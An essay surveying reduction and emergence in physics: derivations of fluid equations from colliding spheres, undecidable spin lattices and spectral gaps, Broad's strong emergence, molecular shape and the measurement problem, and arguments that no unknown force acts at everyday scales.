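Independence is the hard part, because spheres that have collided are no longer independent and may meet again. Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that Boltzmann's equation holds for a short time, by expanding both descriptions in powers of time and matching them term by term. For longer times both series diverge. Kenig (2026), in *On particles and waves*, explains how Deng and colleagues extended the proof to longer times. They divided the time into short layers and started each layer from what they had proved about the previous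 one, instead of going back to time zero. They also tracked how far each group of spheres had departed from independence, writing this as a sum over possible collision histories.

Each time spheres already linked by collisions meet again, the number of possible histories grows by at most a power of |log ε|. But the spheres have to hit a tiny target, so the probability shrinks by a power of ε, which outweighs the growth in histories. Proving this for every pattern of collisions took a long combinatorial argument. A 2024 paper by the same three mathematicians had proved it for spheres in open space, where they eventually fly apart. In the box, two spheres can collide repeatedly, but to meet twice in a row they need a relative velocity almost exactly along one of a few special directions, which is also improbable.

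In the second limit, α goes to infinity. If the velocities near each point start out close to a bell curve, frequent collisions keep them close to one, and the gas can be described by its local density, mean velocity and spread of velocities alone. Earlier mathematicians had shown that these three quantities then obey the equations of fluid mechanics. Deng and colleagues combined those results with their new one to derive the Euler equations for a compressible gas without friction, and the Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations for slow flow with friction and heat conduction.

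The Euler equations that Deng and colleagues derived include the ideal gas law, Nagel's example of reduction. The textbook derivation of that law assumes that the molecules have no preferred direction. Deng and colleagues made statistical assumptions only about the start, when the spheres are almost independent and their velocities near each point closely follow a bell curve. They proved that the velocities stay close to a bell curve as the gas flows. They also had to define density, flow and temperature as averages over spheres, and these definitions serve as bridge laws. Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time but Boltzmann's equation does not, so the direction of time must come from the assumptions about the start, as it does in Albert and Loewer's account.

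### Objections to the derivation

*Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that the result describes a rescaled gas rather than a true fluid. It calls for a theory that works at every density and for a direct derivation that does not pass through Boltzmann's equation. The demand for a direct derivation seems unfair, since Hilbert himself pointed to Boltzmann. Kenig notes that mathematicians have also tried the direct route, but have so far succeeded only with extra assumptions, such as artificial random forces. The objection about density is sound, because the molecules in liquid water fill a large part of the space, and no theorem about a vanishing volume of spheres covers that case.

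A further limitation matters more for the dispute about infinity. Deng and colleagues require α, and also α multiplied by the length of time, to be much smaller than the square root of log|log ε|. For a cubic centimetre of ordinary air, α is about 34,000 and that square root is about 1.7. Even for α to be 10, the diameter of the spheres would have to be less than the width of the box divided by a number with 10⁴³ digits. Only the proof needs this condition, which they say would be hard to improve with their methods. Air obeys the fluid equations, so real gases presumably get close to the limit far sooner. But theorists can calculate how near a magnet of a given size is to the limit, and this theorem doesn't let them do the same for a gas.

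The theorems also assume that the fluid equations have a smooth solution, and they apply only for as long as it lasts. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Awan (2026) points out in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* that this leaves open whether a singularity can form without a force, the case Deng and colleagues treat. If one can, a real fluid would stop following the equations shortly before the singularity, because a finite number of molecules with finite energy cannot reach infinite speed. An atomic description would then be more accurate than the continuum equations.

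Kenig lists the 2024 paper as forthcoming in the *Annals of Mathematics* and cites the paper on fluid equations as a preprint. Yu Deng received a Fields Medal in July 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Yu Deng Wins the Fields Medal 2026* (2026) connects the medal with wider research on random data.

### Crystals and magnets

In 1957 Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright simulated at most a few hundred hard spheres and found that they also freeze, changing from a fluid to a crystal when packed closely enough. This was strong evidence, but not proof, that crystals can form from very simple laws. In 2006 Florian Theil proved that, for a class of forces resembling those between atoms, particles in a plane have their lowest energy in a regular triangular pattern. Duda (2026), in *Why does matter crystallise?*, reports that mathematicians have proved crystallization only for special interactions. For realistic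 forces in three dimensions, it was still an open problem in late November 2026.

Werner Heisenberg devised the standard model of a ferromagnet. Each atom has a quantum spin that can point in any direction, and neighbours have less energy when their spins are parallel. At absolute zero the model is easy to solve because all the spins line up. It is harder to determine whether a three-dimensional magnet stays magnetized at some temperature above zero, as iron does. Federbush (2003), in *A Criterion for Ferromagnetism in the Isotropic Quantum Heisenberg Model*, was still proposing a route to a proof. Yin and Lucas (2026), in *Robust symmetry breaking in gapless quantum magnets*, proved that symmetry breaks in certain other quantum magnets, where the symmetry involves a finite set of alternatives such as up and down. Their result does not cover Heisenberg's model because its spins have a continuous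 range of directions.

Lists of open problems now go out of date quickly. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI released 377 claimed proofs on 6 October 2026, some of them in mathematical physics. Within days it withdrew three of the papers because of a misplaced minus sign, and Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, said several papers in that field were far from proofs. Duda's statement about crystals is more recent than the release, but Federbush's about ferromagnets is 23 years old.

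The lack of a proof is weak evidence that the behaviour does not follow from the laws of the parts. In an antiferromagnet, neighbouring spins prefer to point in opposite directions. Freeman Dyson, Elliott Lieb and Barry Simon proved in 1978 that such magnets order above absolute zero in three dimensions, for all but the smallest spin. Their method relies on a mathematical property that Heisenberg's ferromagnet lacks, so it does not carry over to that model. It would be strange to conclude from this that antiferromagnetism reduces to quantum mechanics and ferromagnetism does not.

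## Undecidable properties of physical models, from 2008

In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) argued that no general method can exist for calculating the large-scale behaviour of a class of spin lattices, which are models of magnets. They took this to strengthen Anderson's case, because it seems to show that some macroscopic facts cannot be deduced from microscopic laws even in principle. Mathematicians may still prove, however, that Heisenberg's ferromagnet, a different model, stays magnetized above absolute zero.

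### The halting problem

A decision problem is a class of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given whole number is prime. It is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly, however long it runs. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves the halting problem. If one did, someone could use it to write a program D that reads the text of any program P, determines whether P would halt when given its own text, then runs forever if P would halt and halts if P would not. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it didn't, so the algorithm cannot exist. Running a program can't establish that it will never halt, because a program still running after a billion steps may stop at the next.

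Undecidability is a property of the whole class of questions. For any single program the answer is either yes or no, so one of two trivial algorithms ("print yes" and "print no") is right, even if nobody knows which. But the theorem does imply that, for any reasonable set of axioms, there are some programs that run forever even though this cannot be proved from those axioms. Otherwise, a computer could determine whether any given program halts by searching through all possible proofs. This result is a form of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931.

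### A magnet that runs programs

Gu and colleagues used the Ising model on a square grid, where each spin is 0 or 1 and interacts only with its four neighbours. They studied the ground state, the arrangement of spins with the lowest energy.

They began with small blocks of spins that carry out logical operations. A simple formula illustrates the idea. Let a and b be input spins and r an output spin, with energy

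E = ab − 2ar − 2br + 3r.

If a and b are both 1, E is 0 when r is 1, and 1 when r is 0. For any other inputs, E is 0 when r is 0, and at least 1 when r is 1. So at the lowest energy, r is 1 exactly when a and b are both 1, which is the logical operation AND. No three spins on a square grid are all neighbours, so a real block needs extra spins to carry values from place to place. Gu and colleagues designed blocks for NAND, the opposite of AND, and NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit.

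They then tiled the grid with such blocks to imitate a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once by a fixed rule. In the simplest automata, a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Some of these, including the one Stephen Wolfram numbered 110, can still run any computer program. In the lattice, each row of blocks computes the automaton's next state from the row above. Other blocks make three copies of each cell's state, because three cells need it at the next step. The pattern of interactions repeats across the lattice, and a magnetic field along the top edge supplies the program. The ground state is a complete record of the program's run, with time running from top to bottom.

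To make the outcome visible on a large scale, Gu and colleagues replaced the copying blocks with much bigger "magnifier" blocks. These still copy the cell's value, but all their remaining spins match it too. If magnifiers contain 99 per cent of the spins, the magnetization (the share of spins that are 1) gives the share of cells that are 1 over the automaton's whole history, to within about one percentage point. That share can depend on what the program does, since some results set off growth that never stops. No algorithm can therefore calculate the magnetization of every such lattice, because it would also answer undecidable questions. Other magnifiers give the same result for correlations between spins and for the number of ground states.

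Gu and colleagues concluded that any macroscopic law about these quantities "must be logically independent of the fundamental interactions". They suggested that nobody has solved the three-dimensional Ising model exactly because no solution exists. Their lattices are more contrived than that model. They need a special field along one edge and a temperature of absolute zero, because heat would cause errors in some blocks. Gu and colleagues expected the result to extend to higher temperatures but did not prove it.

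### The spectral gap

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) does not rely on the special edge, and the spectral gap is a property that physicists often try to calculate. Zach (2015), in *an undecidable quantum physics problem*, quotes Cubitt as calling this the first undecidability result for a major problem "that people would really try to solve".

The spectral gap is the difference in energy between a quantum system's ground state and its next-lowest state. Cubitt and colleagues call a material gapped if it has a single ground state and this gap stays above some fixed amount however large the sample gets. They call it gapless if, in the limit of an infinite sample, the possible energies form a continuous range starting from the ground state. They constructed a family of square lattices, H(1), H(2), H(3), …, in which every site interacts with its neighbours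 in the same way.

1. The interactions favour a quantum state that contains every step of a computation at once, an idea of Richard Feynman's. The computer reads its input n from the binary digits of a number in the interactions, and then runs a program on it.
2. Halting costs a little energy. For one computation this cost fades as the lattice grows, so Cubitt and colleagues added a pattern of tiles that forces the lattice to contain squares of many sizes. Each square runs its own copy of the program for as long as its size allows. If the program halts, every large enough square pays the cost, and the number of such squares grows with the area.
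3. The lattice also has a state of zero energy in which it computes nothing, and the computing states are coupled to a second system known to be gapless. If the program halts, the computing states become too costly, and the zero-energy state is left at the bottom with a gap of at least 1. If the program never halts, the computing states reach down to the ground state and bring the continuous range of energies with them.

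H(n) is therefore gapped exactly when the program halts on input n, and no algorithm can determine whether it is gapped for every n. If the program halts only after a very long time, the lattice looks gapless until it is big enough to contain the whole run, when a gap suddenly appears. No algorithm can calculate this threshold size for the whole family. Physicists who extrapolate from small samples to large ones would wrongly conclude that such a lattice is gapless.

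*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to chains. *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) extended it to interactions with more symmetry. In 2021, Shiraishi and Matsumoto proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a quantum system settles into thermal equilibrium, and Bausch, Cubitt and Watson constructed a model material with an uncomputable phase diagram. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (Tachikawa, 2022) showed that it is also undecidable whether certain theories break supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between two classes of particle.

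Watson, Onorati and Cubitt found in 2022 that coarse-graining doesn't always help. They devised a renormalization procedure for the 2015 lattices. A computer can carry out each step, but no algorithm can determine in general where the steps lead. In the percolation example, by contrast, knowing whether p was above or below one half was enough to predict where they led.

### How fragile the results are

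In 2015 Cubitt and colleagues did not know whether their result would still hold if the interactions changed slightly. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia showed in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) that the result for chains no longer holds after one very simple change.

In the chain, special marker sites divide the line into segments, and each segment runs a copy of the program. Forming a segment of w sites lowers the energy by at most 2^(−2ʷ), which for nine sites is less than 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia added a fixed energy penalty ε for each marker. However small ε is, it outweighs this reduction for all but short segments, so programs that take a long time to halt no longer affect the chain. A computer can then determine whether the chain has a gap by checking chains up to a certain length, which depends on ε but not on the program.

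Real materials always have imperfections of this size, so the chains seem to have no physical counterpart, but other undecidable models may be less delicate. The earlier proofs had concerned finite samples with a particular kind of edge. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, removed this one artificial feature by defining the gap for the interior of an infinite system, and proved that it is still undecidable. They also found an algorithm that calculates upper bounds on the gap that get arbitrarily close to the true value, but no algorithm can determine in general how close they are at any stage.

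### Infinite lattices and single materials

All these results need something infinite. A finite lattice has finitely many arrangements, and a computer with enough time could go through them all. In *Undecidability in Physics* (2024), Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues write that undecidability is a feature of the mathematical model, not of the physical system, and that it always depends on infinitely many particles, infinitely many cases or infinite precision. Their team includes two of the four people who wrote the 2008 paper and all three who wrote the 2015 paper.

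Gu and colleagues had anticipated the objection and granted that most scientists would regard any finite system with finite energy as computable. They answered that even someone with a perfect simulation would not understand the system without concepts such as phase transitions and the renormalization group, which in their view apply only in the infinite limit.

This answer shifts from what can be deduced to what can be understood. It could support a denial of explanatory sufficiency, but that denial can be argued without undecidability. The infinite limit is also a worse guide here than for ordinary magnets, which approximate it when they are large. If a program halts only after 10¹⁰⁰ steps, the infinite lattice has a gap, but any sample that would fit in the observable universe looks gapless. We can then infer nothing about a real lattice from the undecidable fact about the infinite one.

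Even when a family of models is undecidable, physicists can settle the question for some of its members. Affleck and colleagues proved in 1988 that one well-known chain of quantum spins has a gap. Anderson asked in 1973 about magnets on lattices such as the kagome, a pattern of triangles and hexagons. It is still an open question whether the standard kagome magnet has a gap, but Xu and colleagues have proved that any gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbouring spins. Cubitt and colleagues acknowledged that their methods could not show that any famous open problem of this kind is unprovable.

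Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, does give a single explicit case. A lattice is frustration-free if some state minimizes all its interactions at once. Shiraishi describes how to build a lattice that is frustration-free at every size if and only if the standard axioms of mathematics never lead to a contradiction. Gödel proved that such axioms, if consistent, cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that this lattice is frustration-free.

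This is the strongest kind of example for an opponent of reduction, but it does little to show that the special sciences can't be reduced to physics. Anyone who accepts that the axioms are consistent, as most mathematicians do, can immediately deduce that the lattice is frustration-free. The missing premise is mathematical, and no law of magnetism would supply it.

The same problem affects any attempt to infer independent higher-level laws from undecidability. If a law gave the magnetization of each of Gu and colleagues' lattices from a description of its interactions, a computer could use the law to calculate the magnetization of every such lattice, which the 2008 argument rules out. Gu and colleagues suggest that scientists could instead adopt such values as axioms, based on experiments or finite simulations. But an experiment can only examine a finite sample, whose behaviour is computable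 anyway.

A law about uncomputable quantities can sometimes be deduced. Gu and colleagues themselves deduced that the magnetization of their lattices depends on the share of cells that are 1, although no algorithm can calculate either quantity in general.

The undecidable models do provide a case of determination without a finite derivation. The interactions and the field along the edge fix the magnetization of an infinite lattice, but for some lattices its value cannot be proved from a given set of axioms. An ideal reasoner could find the value by surveying infinitely many spins, but not in a finite number of steps. For a finite magnet, a finite number of steps would be enough.

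### Simple patterns in complex automata

Wolfram proposed a related idea, computational irreducibility, in the 1980s. He suggested that for many automata, the only way to find the state after a million steps is to work through a million steps or do something equally laborious. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) gives a precise definition, which is roughly that a process is irreducible if every method of calculating its nth stage passes through results close to all the earlier stages. Zwirn regards irreducibility as the objective core of emergence, but at the time nobody had proved that any process meets the definition.

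Zwirn's examples include Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of white and black squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, changes the square's colour, and moves forward. It wanders with no apparent order for about 10,000 steps, then repeats a pattern of 104 steps that takes it away in a straight line forever. People discovered this by simulating the ant, and a simulation is a deduction from the rules. Irreducibility is therefore no evidence against deducibility. It concerns how long the deduction takes, and Zwirn accepts that a being with a faster mind would be less surprised.

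Even a system with no shortcut for predicting it may behave simply on a large scale. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied all 256 of the simplest automata. They replaced each block of neighbouring cells with a single cell, then looked for a rule for the new cells that gives exactly the same result whether the cells are grouped before or after the automaton runs. Hoel's groupings can fail this test.

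Israeli and Goldenfeld found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. They suspected that they had failed on these only because they lacked the computing power.

Rule 146 shows how the method works. Its cells look random, but three black cells in a row can only come from five in a row one step earlier. The five come from seven, and the seven from nine. Here the method groups the cells in threes and counts a group as black only if all three cells are black. Three steps later, a group is black exactly when it and both its neighbours were black at the start. On this scale, black regions just shrink steadily from their edges.

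Rule 110, which can run any program, also has a predictable coarse description. It is trivial, because it records only where a certain sequence of five cells occurs, and that sequence can appear only at the start, so the description is empty after one step. A more interesting case is an automaton with 14 states that Albert and Culik designed to imitate every other automaton. Their design leaves part of the rule open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld chose that part so that grouping the cells in pairs gives an automaton with four states in which nothing ever changes. This coarser automaton represents three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the complicated activity around them.

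These coarse descriptions leave out the details on which the answer to the halting problem depends, so they do not solve it, but they show that undecidable behaviour at the level of cells need not reach the larger scale. Gu and colleagues' magnifiers show that it can, at least in a lattice built for that purpose. Economists rarely need to know the exact state of every particle in a market, and nobody has given any reason to think that the averages they care about are magnified in this way.

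### Undecidability and a theory of everything

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of everything would be a consistent system with finitely many axioms, and that it would have to include arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements in its language would then have no proof. They identify these with physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole, and conclude that physics needs "non-algorithmic understanding" as well as calculation. They add that the universe cannot be a computer simulation, because a simulation would follow an algorithm.

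Gödel's theorem guarantees that some statements are unprovable, but not that any of them is about black holes. To connect the theorem to physics, Faizal and colleagues cite the results on thermalization, spectral gaps and renormalization. Because thermalization is undecidable in general, they say, any route from quantum gravity to ordinary space must include steps that no algorithm controls. That doesn't follow, because physicists may be able to settle whether the one system that makes up space reaches equilibrium even if no algorithm can settle the question for every system.

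Faizal and colleagues also treat undecidable properties in physics as evidence that nature itself goes beyond algorithms, and they cite the review by Perales-Eceiza and colleagues in support. But Perales-Eceiza and colleagues reject that inference. They say that real systems never fully match the idealized model, so an experiment may give a definite value where the mathematics gives none.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, raises a seemingly decisive objection to the claim about simulation. The Game of Life is a two-dimensional automaton, and no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. Any laptop can still run it, because calculating the next step does not require knowing how the pattern will end. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would need evidence that getting from one moment to the next in nature requires solving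 an undecidable problem, and they offer none.

The argument would also prove too much. Gödel's theorem applies to any consistent theory with a definite list of axioms and enough arithmetic, whatever else the theory is about. An economic theory that met those conditions would be incomplete in the same way as a physical one.

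## Strong emergence and its critics, 1925 to 2026

The undecidable lattices contain nothing beyond their spins and the forces on them. Strong emergentists believe that some real wholes also have powers or laws that the laws of their parts do not fix. The philosopher C. D. Broad gave this view its classic statement in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), where one of his examples was common salt.

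### Broad on salt

Broad thought that nobody could deduce the properties of salt from complete knowledge of sodium and chlorine, both alone and in other compounds such as sodium sulphate and silver chloride. One would also need a law linking this arrangement of atoms to the properties of salt, and chemists could discover that law only by studying samples of salt. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could see every atom and do any calculation. If Broad was right about chemistry, even the archangel could not predict the properties of salt without observing a sample.

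This view is compatible with the parts determining the properties of the whole, because the same arrangement of atoms always has the same properties. But Broad denied that these properties could be deduced from the laws of the parts.

Two years later Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bond, and calculated about two thirds of the bond's measured strength. In the 1960s Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated a value that differed from the best measurement by about one part in 10,000. Gerhard Herzberg's new measurement in 1970 agreed with their calculation. Broad's claim about chemical bonds was coherent but turned out to be false. *Definability in the Real Universe* (2011) says that the reputation of the emergentists "never quite recovered".

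Broad also thought the archangel could work out the structure of ammonia but not its smell, and quantum mechanics did not refute this example. In 2006 the philosopher David Chalmers still considered consciousness the one clear case of strong emergence. On this kind of view, extra laws could link brain states to experiences without changing how any particle moves, so measurements of particles could neither support nor refute those laws. Most other strong emergentists claim that wholes affect what their parts do, which experiments can test.

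### New powers and altered parts

Jessica Wilson's book *Metaphysical Emergence* (2021) defines two kinds of emergence. A weakly emergent feature has only some of its realizer's powers. An itch, for example, might have its brain state's power to cause scratching but not its power to affect a scanner. A strongly emergent feature has at least one power that its realizer lacks. One premise of Kim's exclusion argument is that every caused physical event has a sufficient physical cause. Weak emergence is therefore compatible with this premise, while strong emergence requires rejecting it.

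Wilson connects powers with fundamental interactions such as electromagnetism, so a new power would require a new interaction. One sign of a new interaction would be an apparent violation of a conservation law. Physicists saw such a sign in the 1920s, when electrons from radioactive nuclei seemed to carry away too little energy. Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, took the rest, and physicists later attributed the decay to a new force, the weak nuclear force.

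Nobody has found a comparable discrepancy in a living thing. In 1894 the physiologist Max Rubner showed that the heat a dog gave off matched the energy in its food to within 1 per cent. But this is a coarse test, because 1 per cent of a resting person's power use is about one watt, whereas roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules can open a channel in a nerve cell. Wilson's own candidate for strong emergence is free will, partly because people experience their choices as not settled by physical laws. That experience is weak evidence, since nobody can tell by introspection whether the ions in their brain are moving as physics predicts.

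In *Reduction and Emergence in Science and Philosophy* (2016), Carl Gillett suggested that parts may have powers in some complex wholes that they do not have in simpler systems. Belonging to the whole would change what the parts can do, but the whole would not exert an additional force on them. Gillett treats this as a hypothesis for scientists to test.

Confirming Gillett's proposal would require finding a part that departs from the laws physicists had established in simpler systems, even after accounting for all its surroundings. A change in behaviour alone is not enough. A free neutron decays after about 15 minutes on average, but a neutron in a stable nucleus never does. The same laws explain both facts, because decay inside the nucleus would require more energy than is available.

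Physicists have made one very precise comparison of this kind. They can calculate the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, either from the magnetism of a single trapped electron or from the electrical resistance of thin semiconductor layers containing billions of electrons. The two values agree to within a few parts in a hundred million. This is evidence against the idea that electrons are altered in semiconductors, though it is much weaker evidence about proteins or brains.

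### Where quantum theory might stop

The physicists Barbara Drossel and George Ellis believe that strong emergence already occurs in ordinary matter. In "Strong Emergence in Condensed Matter Physics" (2021), Drossel argued that no quantum wavefunction describes all the atoms of a warm solid. Theorists never derive the behaviour of solids from such a wavefunction alone, and Drossel takes their extra assumptions about heat and randomness to reflect real limits of quantum theory. Ellis often uses the example of a computer, in which the running program controls the voltage in a transistor, and that voltage controls whether electrons flow.

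The computer example requires no new physics. The voltage comes from charges in the transistor and its wiring, and the program is a pattern of charges in memory. A physicist would have to take the voltage as given only if they described the flowing electrons and left out the rest of the computer.

Drossel's claim about warm matter is more serious. In 2018 Drossel and Ellis proposed that the heat in a measuring device interrupts the normal quantum evolution of whatever it measures. Experimenters could support this by showing that a large, warm object fails to behave as a wave even after accounting for every disturbance from outside. So far, their results have agreed with standard quantum theory instead. In 2004 Lucia Hackermüller and colleagues sent molecules of 70 carbon atoms through an interferometer, a device in which waves combine and leave a pattern of stripes. Hot molecules emit light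 that reveals where they are, and standard quantum theory predicts that this makes the stripes fade. When the team heated the molecules to thousands of degrees, the stripes faded by the predicted amount. In 2025 Sebastian Pedalino and colleagues reported interference with clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms. These clusters are still far smaller than a measuring device, so Drossel and Ellis could still be right about larger objects.

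In *The problem of what exists*, a paper based on a 2005 lecture, Davies tried to allow for strong emergence by treating the laws of physics as limited in precision. Following the physicist Rolf Landauer, he assumed that a law can be no more exact than the calculations the actual universe could carry out. Seth Lloyd had estimated that all the matter in the observable universe has processed at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information since the Big Bang. If a system is too complicated to specify within that limit, the laws governing its parts may not fully determine its behaviour, and new organizing principles could determine the rest without contradicting those laws.

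Davies drew a testable prediction from this. A general state of 400 entangled two-state particles has 2⁴⁰⁰ amplitudes, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, so a quantum computer with more than about 400 entangled components should not work as designed. In 2025 physicists at IBM entangled 120 of these components in a single state. Entangling 400 in the same kind of state would still not be a good test, because that state has a very short description (all the components read 0, or all read 1). A good test would require a machine that passes through states with no short description and still produces a checkable answer.

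Davies also suggested that life might begin at this limit because, by his count, the number of possible proteins exceeds it once a chain has more than about 60 amino acids, roughly the size of the smallest working proteins. But there are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 60 has only about 10⁷⁸ possible sequences. Counting sequences alone, a chain needs about 93 amino acids to exceed the limit. The number of possible proteins also seems to be the wrong quantity, because calculating how one protein folds doesn't require listing all the others.

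### Molecular shape

Robin Hendry revived Broad's claim about chemistry in a subtler form. Quantum chemists calculate a molecule's behaviour from its Hamiltonian, a mathematical expression for its energy. Hendry distinguished the *resultant* Hamiltonian, which includes only the electrons, the nuclei and the forces between them, from the *configurational* Hamiltonian. The latter also assumes that the nuclei are in particular places, which chemists usually choose because they already know the molecule's shape. Hendry concluded that the shape does not come from the physics of the particles, and that molecular structure is strongly emergent and constrains how the particles move.

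Hendry's best examples are isomers, which are different molecules made of the same atoms. Ethanol and methoxymethane both consist of two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and an oxygen, so they have the same resultant Hamiltonian. He also pointed out that a resultant Hamiltonian has no preferred direction. It therefore seems to imply that hydrogen chloride has no electric dipole moment, although chemists measure one.

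Franklin and Seifert (2021), in *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is The Measurement Problem*, replied that these puzzles are not specific to chemistry. They began with the philosopher Tim Maudlin's observation that three attractive claims about quantum mechanics cannot all be true:

- a system's wavefunction describes it completely;
- the wavefunction always changes according to Schrödinger's equation or another linear equation like it;
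- measurements have definite outcomes.

Some molecules come in left- and right-handed forms. As with ammonia's two pyramids, the state of lowest energy is an equal combination of the two, but chemists always find one or the other. The same conflict arises in the measurement problem, where a measuring device should end up in a combination of two readings but shows only one. Franklin and Seifert argue that isomers and dipoles raise the measurement problem too, so whatever solves it will also explain the shapes chemists observe.

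The three main types of solution to the measurement problem each give up a different claim. In the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of the universe, and a molecule has a definite shape within a branch. In the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles always have positions, which the wavefunction doesn't include. Collapse theories change Schrödinger's equation. Franklin and Seifert add that under the first two, a molecule on its own often has no shape that a chemist would recognize. If so, the lack of such a shape in the quantum description isn't a defect.

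*The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) still lists why measurements have definite outcomes as a fundamental open question. The answer could matter for strong emergence. In the collapse theory that Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published in 1986, each particle spontaneously collapses about once every 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million years. An object with 10²³ particles therefore undergoes about ten million collapses per second, which is why it always has a definite position. This law is new physics, but a reductionist could accept it because it governs individual particles and the behaviour of large objects follows from it. Drossel and Ellis instead make collapse depend on the kind of whole a particle belongs to, which a reductionist could not accept.

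Fortin and Lombardi (2021), in *Is the problem of molecular structure just the quantum measurement problem?*, answered that solving the measurement problem would not be enough to account for structure as chemists understand it. *Relational quantum mechanics, causal composition, and molecular structure* (2024) similarly objects that scientists generally lack detailed models of how interactions shape molecules. Franklin and Seifert had conceded part of this. They aimed to explain why the resultant Hamiltonian does not pick out one observed shape, not to justify the positions chemists assume in practice.

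Much of Hendry's case can be answered without solving the measurement problem. A lone hydrogen chloride molecule in its lowest state has no preferred direction, so its average dipole is indeed zero. But in that state the two nuclei are still about 0.13 nanometres apart, give or take 6 per cent. The Schrödinger equation predicts that the molecule will tend to line up with an electric field, and physicists can measure the dipole from that response.

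A Hamiltonian determines how a system's state can change, but not which state the system is in, and this matters for isomers. Ethanol has about half an electronvolt less energy than methoxymethane, so the lower state is almost purely ethanol rather than an equal mixture. A bottle contains methoxymethane because of how somebody made it, and it stays that way because tunnelling into ethanol would take far too long. An ideal reasoner who knows the physical facts as well as the laws would also know how it was made.

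Theorists have also begun to calculate molecules' shapes without assuming them first. *The emergence of molecular structure from quantum theory*, which McKenzie published in June 2026, explains how. The full wavefunction gives a probability for every arrangement of the nuclei. The heavy nuclei move little, so for many molecules the probability has one sharp peak. The arrangement at the peak is the molecule's shape, and experimenters find it by scattering X-rays, neutrons or electrons. Lucas Lang and colleagues developed a definition of shape of this kind that allows for rotation and for identical nuclei. They applied it to three deuterium nuclei with two electrons and obtained the triangle that experimenters had observed.

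Such calculations are possible only for very small molecules, so Hendry can say that nobody has derived the shape of styrene from its 16 nuclei and 56 electrons alone. But to support strong emergence, someone would have to find a molecule that departs from what the full equation predicts. Physicists have found none where they can make the comparison precisely. In 2019 Mariusz Puchalski and colleagues calculated the energy needed to split a hydrogen molecule without treating its nuclei as fixed, and their result agreed with experiment to about one part in a billion.

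### Room for an unknown force

Sean Carroll has a more general argument against forces that appear only in complex things. It concerns the Core Theory, Frank Wilczek's name for the standard model of particle physics together with Einstein's theory of gravity. In *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), Wilczek wrote that physicists have tested the Core Theory's equations far more accurately, and under more extreme conditions, than chemistry or biology requires. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), Carroll argues that no undiscovered physics could matter at everyday scales.

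The argument relies on effective field theories, which describe nature up to some maximum energy. Physicists can tell from such a theory where it should hold, and unknown heavier particles have less effect at lower energies. Physicists have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while everyday processes stay below about 10⁹ and chemical reactions involve only a few electronvolts per molecule. The effect of a new particle often shrinks with the square of the energy. In that case, an effect that becomes large only above 10¹¹ electronvolts is weaker by a factor of about 10²⁰ at 10 electronvolts.

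Physicists are also unlikely to have missed a light particle that interacts appreciably with ordinary matter. Quantum field theory implies that colliding ordinary matter can produce any such particle. At CERN in the 1990s, physicists measured how often the Z boson, a carrier of the weak force, decays into particles they cannot see. The rate matched the three known kinds of neutrino and left almost no room for any others. Searches for new long-range forces show that any such force would have to be weaker than gravity over distances the size of a brain. The gravitational pull between the two halves of a human brain is less than a hundred-millionth of a newton.

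Carroll does not call this a proof, because it assumes that quantum field theory itself holds in people and other complex things. In *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020), the physicist Don Page objected that there is "virtually no direct evidence" on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. The objection is fair, since nobody has tracked the electrons in a working brain with anything like the precision of an accelerator experiment, but the indirect evidence is strong. In the Core Theory, an electron responds only to the fields at its own location, whether or not the surrounding atoms belong to a brain.

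In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, Carroll and Parola (2024) ask what the laws would have to look like if strong emergence were real. They treat a theory as a set of possible states and a rule for how those states change. They say a higher level emerges when grouping the lower-level states before time passes gives at least approximately the same result as grouping them afterward, as in Israeli and Goldenfeld's automata. They distinguish four types of emergence.

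| Type | How the higher level relates to the lower | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It groups the states of a system that need not have separate parts | Classical motion from a quantum wave |
| 1 | Each larger thing consists of particular smaller things | The motion of the Earth's centre of mass |
| 2 | Some higher-level things depend on smaller things scattered widely | A treaty between countries |
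| 3 | Some higher-level variables do not depend on the lower level at all | Consciousness, according to some theories |

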